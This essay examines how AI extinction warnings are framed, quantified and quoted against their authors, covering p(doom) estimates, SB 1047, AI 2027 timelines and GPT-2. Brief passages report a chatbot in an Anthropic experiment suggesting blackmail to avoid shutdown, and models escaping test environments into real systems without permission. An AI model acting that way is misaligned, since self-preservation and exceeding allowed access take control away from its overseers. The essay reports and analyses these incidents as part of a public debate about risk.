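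### How alike the two situations are

In 1988 nearly all climate researchers accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so Schneider could start there and attach his caveats to how much and how soon. AI researchers disagree about whether the worst danger is real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The article cites no survey, and an expert could reject the word "imminent" while still expecting trouble within ten years. But an advocate who included every caveat would have to begin by admitting that many people who know the subject disagree, which is a bigger concession than any Schneider had to make.

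Some of the people who warn about AI risk also build AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, had already described such admissions as an advantage for AI campaigners, because for a long time few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem.

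These admissions are also hard to interpret. A builder who warns about AI may be speaking against their own interest, or may be boasting about how powerful the product is. To rule out the boast, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger stayed, and anyone who stays has to explain why they are still building the thing they fear. Climate scientists never had to explain this, because they didn't run coal companies. According to Coxon, as summarised in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, researchers stay because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

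Warming arrives gradually, so people can check part of a forecast before the worst of it comes true. If the forecast is three degrees, they can measure the first half degree. AI has produced alarming incidents too, but they can't be measured as partial progress toward human extinction. In the summer of 2026, according to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Two people can accept every fact about these escapes and still disagree about whether they bring extinction any closer.

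Readers argued about this in the comments on the 2024 communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. One complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything that should happen before the catastrophe they warn of, so nobody can test their theory in time. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that forecasts for 2100 almost always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. That is a good answer, and Hausfather and colleagues relied on such intermediate forecasts when they checked old climate projections. But it doesn't prove that every sound forecast has checkable stages. As a fourth reader noted, people guessed from watching birds that humans would fly, long before anyone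 knew the steps.

Scoring an extinction forecast is harder still. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

| Stated chance of extinction within ten years | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
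| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so the only scores people can work out will always favour whoever gave the lowest number, however large the risk was. Survival is still some evidence. Someone who put the risk over ten years at 1% gave survival a probability of 0.99, while someone who said 10% gave it 0.90. Ten safe years would therefore favour the first forecast over the second by only 1.1 to 1, but over a forecast of 90% by about 10 to 1. A decade without disaster would count heavily against the most confident pessimists and hardly at all against the moderate ones, though the public might well lump them together.

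Climate scientists and AI risk advocates also expect to spend different lengths of time warning people. Schneider did it for nearly forty years, and a scientist who expects a career like that has a selfish reason to protect their credibility. An advocate who expects the decisive events by 2030 has less reason to care about their credibility in 2050. Advocates who think disaster is likely also have less to fear from exaggerating, because they would have to live with the lost trust only if the disaster didn't happen. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 90% should expect a 10% chance of that, compared with 90% for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%.

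But those who are wrong will find out quickly. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how people came to see the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although the science never supported that. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. According to the essay, the same thing is starting to happen with predicted dates for human-level AI.

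### Drama for the public, restraint for officials

AI risk advocates on YouTube face Schneider's original temptation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. He hadn't invented the detail, but he had moved it to the title, which is all most people would read. The campaign group ControlAI has also learned how much reach can vary. All the videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million.

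When advocates talk to politicians, the pressure is often to understate the risk instead. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied with a much greater worry, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares, who works at MIRI, thinks that advocates regularly understate their fears to seem respectable, and that listeners notice. He calls this cowardice because they leave out what they think is the real problem. In his view, someone can be courageous and still be polite or admit that others disagree.

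Soares's evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title, but Soares also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised it in private would do so in public. Those members, who know their voters better than Soares does, apparently made the calculation he wants advocates to stop making.

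The courage Soares describes can also involve dropping a caveat. He complains that advocates get lost in arguments over whether the chance of AI killing everyone is above 90% or "only" about 25%, and then sound unsure in front of an official. He would rather advocates began with what they are sure of, that companies are recklessly building something they don't understand. This is good advice if the official should do the same thing at 25% as at 90%. One participant in the discussion said the difference does matter, because at 25% a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off. That person therefore couldn't honestly tell anyone "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop.

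Even someone arguing for candour can make the experts sound more united than they are. In the same discussion, Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the danger was really small. Other readers named a well-known sceptic who had put it at around 1%, and one said they had met educated people who put it that low. Soares replied that he had written "most anyone" to allow for exceptions.

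### The California bill

Soares's main example of too much caution is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While some of his friends were helping to draft it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity with extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't take his advice. He says the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth", and the legislature removed those before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

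A friend who had worked on the bill concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong. The friend reasoned that if a weak bill was slightly too controversial, a strong one would have been hopeless, and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought these objections showed that politicians saw AI as an ordinary industry. He thought the bill itself encouraged this view, because people who really believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

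He admits that the veto couldn't settle whether he or his friend was right, because each found support in it for what they already thought. His quotations don't help much either, since Cruz and Vance are national politicians talking about regulation in general, and neither had a vote on SB 1047.

One commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill that openly addressed the risk of extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he added that hindsight might be colouring his memory. He also argued that the actual bill did harm because it implied that annual reports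 could more or less deal with the problem. The commenter still thought the bill would have reduced the risk of AI taking over.

Soares and the commenter were judging the bill by different standards. The commenter has the better argument about how to get a law passed in 2024, and Soares hardly contests it. Soares may be right about how to make people understand the danger, but he offers little evidence beyond a book published a year later. His friend thought the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their view of what politicians would tolerate, but was still unsure whether the same boldness would have worked in 2023.

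### Is it lying to keep quiet?

Leahy and Alfour (2023) made a harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) to stop, but thought a stop politically impossible. These people avoided outright lies, but they argued publicly for something milder and hid their real view so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying. They said it also isolated those who did call for a stop. People had often told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

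Schneider and his critics disagreed about how much honesty could give way to effectiveness. Leahy and Alfour say it should not give way at all, and that someone should be honest even if they believe honesty makes disaster more likely. They also argue that honesty works better in the long run, since every lie makes it easier for others to lie and harder for allies to find each other.

In the most popular reply, the writer objected to the word "lie". They thought that hiding a belief might be misleading, or even dishonest, but that few people would call it a lie. They also defended arguing for a second-best policy. In their example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance is being perfectly honest, unless they deny wanting $20.

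In *on lies and liars*, Alfour returned to the first objection. In the worst version he had met, a critic argued that leaving things out can't count as lying, because the oath that witnesses take in court has to mention "the whole truth" separately. Schneider had used the same oath in 1989 to make the opposite point. The critic may be right about what "lying" means, but a witness who left things out for that reason would still have broken the oath.

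Leahy and Alfour had accused Paul Christiano by name of the "loudest silence". Christiano, a researcher, supported responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to stop developing more capable models if their safety measures fall behind. On the same day, he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further than company policies could. But he said it would be costly and the world wasn't united behind it, and a pause in Western countries alone might not help. He thought very good policies, backed by regulation, could cut the risk tenfold. He added that people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible", and that the name might therefore be wrong.

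Christiano had stated both his ideal and his compromise, as the minimum-wage argument requires, but he needed a long article to do it, and the policies already had a short, reassuring name. One reader expected the public to take "responsible scaling policy" to mean that it was safe to carry on. Another thought that nobody should press scientists to endorse the most extreme solution. Ending capitalism might solve climate change, this reader said, but climate scientists wouldn't help their cause by saying so. A third replied that scientists can say a measure would solve the problem without recommending it, and can say in the same sentence what they think is achievable.

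*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a published conversation prompted by the accusation. One speaker had held opinions much like Leahy and Alfour's but softened them after moving to Washington. The ideas took a long time to explain, and the speaker had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. The speaker was tempted to mention the main worry briefly and then move on to something closer to the policy under discussion "and still true". Part of the difficulty is that meetings, like Schneider's television appearances, leave little time to explain.

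But the same speaker thought that advocates were systematically misleading officials about how worried they were, often through their tone. A sentence such as "AI has immense potential, but also immense risks" contains nothing false, but it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we might all die. The other speaker was less forgiving, and complained about a witness who answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. If the witness had an estimate, that answer withheld what the senator had asked for.

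MIRI decided to avoid the bind by saying what its staff believe. In its strategy, it wrote that well-meaning people had advised it to be more diplomatic and that it was ignoring their advice: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." It expects candor to work because it thinks audiences are tired of political manipulation and that only the full message will produce measures as drastic as the ones it wants. It also argues that other groups already deliver what it calls the watered-down version. MIRI therefore escapes the bind only if it is right about audiences, whereas Leahy and Alfour would be candid even if they were wrong about them.

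The reader who complained about MIRI's lack of testable predictions began by praising its honesty. The reader believed that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while the reader's own estimate was below 20%. When speakers are candid, the audience learns what they believe but still has to find out whether those beliefs are well founded.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

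If the public doesn't respond to warnings of extinction, being candid about that risk may achieve little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues this from a survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and so saw every message about three times. Each question asked which message would be most likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition, and which would be least likely.

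Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which also varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble caring about dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Other surveys give a similar ranking. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites one by Anthropic in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue. It also says climate campaigners wasted years on facts and fear before they tried talking about everyday life.

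The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. It also records only what people say would move them. People in the focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a reason for caution about the winning theme. The paper's summary slightly overstates the result by saying that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In the detailed findings, it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

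The survey also came before September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views within days, and described an esoteric debate turning into a gut-level question for millions of ordinary people. Viewing a post is not the same as signing a petition, and attention may fade, but the views are evidence against the idea that most people can't engage with the subject.

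Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent extinction, and they hope anger about nearer harms will produce laws that also guard against it. Public concern over chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. In a footnote to fellow members of the AI safety community, they say early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act, so they are proposing to recruit the public with reasons other than their own.

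### When a topic becomes a disguise

A campaigner who worries about both extinction and harm to children can give a talk only about children without deceiving anyone. The minimum-wage example fits this case badly, although it seems to justify going further. Someone who supports $15 an hour knows which direction the campaigner wants to go in and can guess that $20 might be next, but someone who signs a petition about chatbots and teenagers can't guess that its organisers want to control superintelligence.

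A better test is whether listeners would make the same decision if they knew the advocates' full reasons. Suppose a mother signs a petition for safety tests on chatbots. If the tests would protect her children, she gets what she signed for, whatever else the organisers fear. But if the organisers designed the tests mainly to catch models that might escape human control, and expect them to do little for children, they have used her. The plan to start with nearer harms and move on to broader laws could pass or fail this test, depending on how well the laws deal with the harm in the slogan.

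Direct questions are a stricter test of honesty than the petition. If a legislator asks "What worries you most?" and an advocate who worries most about extinction says "jobs," the answer is false. Many ordinary meetings fall between these two cases, where nobody asks the question. Soares's rule for these meetings is for advocates to ask themselves whether they have conveyed "the real core of the situation and its direness" as they see it, which he distinguishes from causing as much concern as possible. That rule is demanding for a meeting about teenage suicide but reasonable for one about how to regulate the most powerful models.

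Advocates can also start with a familiar harm and then name the risk they are leading up to. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends beginning with shared values and real incidents, and treats worry about unemployment as a way to introduce the subject of people losing control over their lives. It tells speakers to avoid hyperbole and not to hide their uncertainty, because the uncertainty "is part of the problem". Speakers who follow this advice get the benefit of a popular topic and still disclose their own fears.

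### "Greater than 10 percent"

A stated probability should be the most candid form of warning, since it expresses both fear and doubt in one number. Hubinger's post supporting Coxon is a good test. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also stressed that current models posed little risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

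Hubinger's statement does quite well by Schneider's standards. In a few seconds, he said what might happen, gave odds and a time period, and made clear that the number was his own estimate. But he gave no upper limit, so a reader can't tell whether he meant 11% or 60%. News headlines shortened the statement further. City AM's headline mentioned the killing but left out the number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the number but attached it to the word "could", which, read literally, changes a 10% chance that something will happen into a 10% chance that it is possible. Neither headline mentioned the point about current models.

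Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Schneider answered a similar complaint by saying that there are no statistics on the future and somebody has to judge. That reply is weaker here because Schneider could point to an earlier warm period to support his odds on sea level, while Hubinger's number depends on arguments about machines that don't exist yet.

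Still, removing the number wouldn't remove the impression of expertise, because Hubinger's job title would still accompany the claim that "AI could kill all humans". Readers would also have supplied their own odds, as the technology experts did with bird flu in 2005. Saying where the figure comes from answers Gold's objection better, and takes one more sentence.

These catastrophe probabilities, often called p(doom), measure different things, though people quote them as if they measured the same one. *We're Not Ready*, whose author discloses being married to Anthropic's president, gives a range for the probability of a world run by misaligned AI. Dahlgren collects several more figures.

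| Who | Figure | Outcome | Condition or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Leahy and Alfour | Over 10% | Everyone dies | If progress towards general AI doesn't stop |
| *We’re Not Ready* | 10–90% | A world run by misaligned AI | Sufficiently advanced AI |
| Jonas Vollmer, in Dahlgren | 20% | AI kills people and runs the world | None given |
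| Buck Shlegeris, in Dahlgren | 40% | AI takes over | None given |
| Max Tegmark, in Dahlgren | Over 90% | Humans lose control | If companies may freely launch superintelligence |

Tegmark's figure is nine times as high as Hubinger's, but it is his estimate of the chance of losing control without a regulator, and people might survive a loss of control. The two men could both be right, so a journalist who compares the percentages without the last two columns will report a disagreement that may not exist.

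One person can also honestly hold two estimates of the same risk. Suppose an expert puts the danger at 50% based on the arguments alone, but settles on 20% after taking seriously equally well-informed colleagues who put it at 5%. An advocate may be tempted to quote the 50% to frighten people or the 20% to seem respectable. Either is honest if the speaker explains which estimate it is, and giving both would also show the audience how much the experts disagree.

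## How have AI warnings been quoted against the people who gave them?

In February 2019 OpenAI gave one of the best-known AI warnings when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed in, and released only a much smaller version. The warning didn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but people have attributed it to OpenAI ever since, often as a joke about how harmless the model turned out to be. Critics have similarly dropped conditions from later warnings, made their dates sound more definite, or taken the warnings as proof of a hidden motive. Faults in some of the warnings made this easier.

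### "Too dangerous to release"

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

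According to that day's *Guardian* headline, the creators said the program "may be" too dangerous to release, but later writers dropped the "may be". In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, a short online summary, AbuAssar puts the version without "may be" in quotation marks as OpenAI's own verdict, just above genuine quotations that don't contain it.

The phrase describes what OpenAI did fairly accurately. A company that withholds a model because people might misuse it does think the model is too risky to release, at least for now. But people now cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of doomsday, when OpenAI had worried about spam. They also leave out OpenAI's words "not sure", which undercut the claim that its warning was overconfident.

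OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave selected partners the full model, which had 1.5 billion. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the company's follow-up report, which found no malicious use of the versions then available. Partners' research had confirmed that GPT-2 could write text as credible as *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November and, according to MIT Technology Review, considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

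Critics can fairly complain that OpenAI never said what result would have shown its caution to be unnecessary. If nobody misused the small versions, the danger may have been imaginary, the staging may have worked, or spammers may have been waiting for something better. The five copies are some evidence that staging did not work, although some of the groups that made them also released theirs in stages.

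### Airstrikes in *Time*

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *Time* that a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. He thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. To enforce the halt, he wrote, governments should track sales of the specialised chips and, if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

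The next day a Fox News reporter told the White House press secretary that, according to an expert, everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause. The reporter left out the expert's "most likely" and the condition that somebody builds a superhuman AI. On social media, critics reduced the enforcement passage to a call for bombing data centres, and some described it as a call for nuclear strikes.

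The reporter's cut did little harm, since Yudkowsky immediately went on to call the deaths the obvious thing that would happen. "Bombing data centres" is also a fair summary, provided the audience knows that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, not private saboteurs. "Nuclear strikes" is false, because he proposed an ordinary airstrike and accepted the risk that the other side might escalate. But he had also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so he himself had closely linked stopping AI with nuclear war.

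Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that if he had meant the first use of nuclear weapons, he would have said so plainly. He did not withdraw the proposal, and in a note added to an online copy of the article, he defended naming the force behind any serious treaty instead of using a euphemism. His colleague Soares recommends such bluntness to other advocates, but it gave Yudkowsky's critics their best quote to use against him.

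### The year in the title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over AI research in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that its authors' median date for human-level AI was somewhat later than the date in the story, which was "something like our mode".

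The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, and the median falls in 2029, when the running total reaches 55%. This forecaster can honestly name 2027 as the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance that the event will happen in some other year or never.

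The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was franker than the footnote. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he said that vague stories are more likely to come true but detailed ones let people think through specific possibilities. That is a good reason to write a detailed story but a weaker one for putting the year in the title, which is the part people repeat.

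In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI possibly destroying humanity. The *Guardian*'s article, which the *Irish Examiner* ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date. The business magazine *Inc.* ran a headline saying an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", three years earlier than in the worst ending of the team's scenario.

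In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project team replied that reporters had made them sound confident about 2027, compared an old mode with a new median, and mistaken Lifland's settings in an online model for Kokotajlo's. They conceded that they had not reported the old medians "very prominently". They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default settings.

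Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Anyone who measured Kokotajlo's change from 2027 therefore overstated it by about a year. But the newspapers were right that both men's forecasts had become much later in nine months.

Then the forecasts moved forward again. The milestones in this table differ, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

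| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | Median about 2070 |
| November 2020 | The same | Median about 2030 |
| December 2022 | The same | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | Median 2028 |
| January 2026 | The same | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep over all its programmers | Median mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
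| August 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely during 2027 |

When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts that April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they reminded readers that they had promised to move "in both directions". The November change was much bigger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Their model was wrong in the opposite direction from the one the January headlines implied.

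Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 alone, and a critic could say this shows he doesn't know when AI will arrive. He would agree, since the team has always called itself highly uncertain. Forecasters should also change their numbers when the evidence changes, and outsiders can count these changes only because the team published them. But the full title of the November update says it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", while the forecast itself gives only a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments do slow AI down and 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, the forecast will remain untested, but people will still be able to quote the title.

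### Fear as a business strategy

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", Clark compared people facing AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He also called himself an optimist about what the technology could do.

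David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. He hadn't misquoted Clark, but he treated the essay as a tactic and hardly addressed whether its argument was right.

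People with quite different politics had made the same charge before. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against present-day harms from AI, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they don't want, though he conceded that most of them meant well.

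SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic supported in 2025, placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties fell on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on most startups, which makes Sacks's charge of a plot against startups seem unlikely. His suspicion about Anthropic's motive is harder to dismiss, because a company with a reputation for caution may win customers when people are frightened, whether or not its founders are. But Clark and the Amodeis put their names to worries about misuse in 2019, before Anthropic existed, which suggests that they didn't invent the fear to suit the company.

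Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Dario Amodei published a statement in which he pointed to the exemption for smaller companies, listed policies that Anthropic and the administration agreed on, and said he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

### A slowdown in court

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Because competition law might forbid this, he asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also delay its stock-market listing.

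Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, they argued that customers would get less for their subscriptions because the industry's chief rivals had agreed that progress should be slower than competition would make it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), a fuller version of the story, adds that the plaintiffs trace the agreement to a July statement by senior employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

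The plaintiffs can reasonably use the September exchange as evidence. Competitors can reach an agreement in public as well as in secret, and four of them had endorsed the same restraint within hours. But supporting a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. Amodei's caveat could help either side, because asking for a waiver suggests both that the sensitive talks had not begun and that he knew they would be legally risky.

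Altman's reply would be the most misleading if shortened. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". If the last few words were cut, he would seem to be offering to collude at once, but the full sentence could refer to safety work that OpenAI would do by itself, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to.

The July statement is weaker evidence. Its signers called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. The plaintiffs can find a conspiracy in the statement only by treating the signers' explanation of why no company would slow down alone as the start of a private arrangement.

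The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used the executives' own warning against them by saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit.

### The man who said he acted alone

Schneider's critics quoted his remarks about how to get a message across, which were more useful to them than anything he said about the climate. The closest case in 2026 is Jacob Coxon's. His resignation from Anthropic that September drew a great deal of attention, and he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that he had also denied working with any outside organisation. Unnamed sources told the outlet that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking his interviews. One said the firm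 had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on large models. (The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors fund much AI safety work.) In his account, Coxon brought his fears to the laboratories rather than acquiring them there. Part of Goertzel's evidence was a 2022 scholarship, though he conceded that its exact size was "online gossip". He also thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt.

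A warning is no less true because the person giving it hired a publicist or had believed it for years. But Coxon's history does matter to anyone who was persuaded by the picture of a programmer converted by what he saw at work. A false denial would be more serious, but the evidence for one comes from anonymous sources. Schneider's critics could quote his own description of his strategy, an advantage Coxon's critics lack.

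Other writers extended the accusation to the whole movement. In the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. Wang's evidence is mostly about who had funded, employed or donated alongside whom, and includes one research institute's account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Any open letter with 1,300 signatures needs coordination, and these ties show that the people behind the July statement moved in the same circles, not that anyone misled the public.

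*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) concludes that the charge of running a campaign fits the accusers as well. Tyler Johnston, who writes from the safety side, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked just after Coxon resigned. He traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, and acknowledged that well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI and deserve scrutiny. Simultaneous posting is weak evidence of a plan on either side, since a widely reported resignation will prompt both supporters and opponents to post at the same time.

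### Crying wolf

In 1976, Helmut Landsberg accused Schneider's generation of crying wolf, and AI risk advocates face the same charge. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose raised it with a panel in late 2024, saying that people were discounting the predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

In early 2025, a writer sympathetic to AI safety looked for failed predictions of AI catastrophe. She found that critics who alleged such failures hardly ever cited one, so she asked on Twitter for any specific forecast whose date had passed. Nobody produced an example that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of her followers agreed with her about AI, so this is only modest evidence that no such forecasts exist, though it is stronger evidence that the most popular examples are wrong.

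Some of those examples gave no date, including the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's *Time* article. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, did give a range in 2023, when he said he expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, or by 2043 at the latest. Critics also count calls for regulation as predictions, but someone who wants rules for models above a certain size may think the chance of disaster is small.

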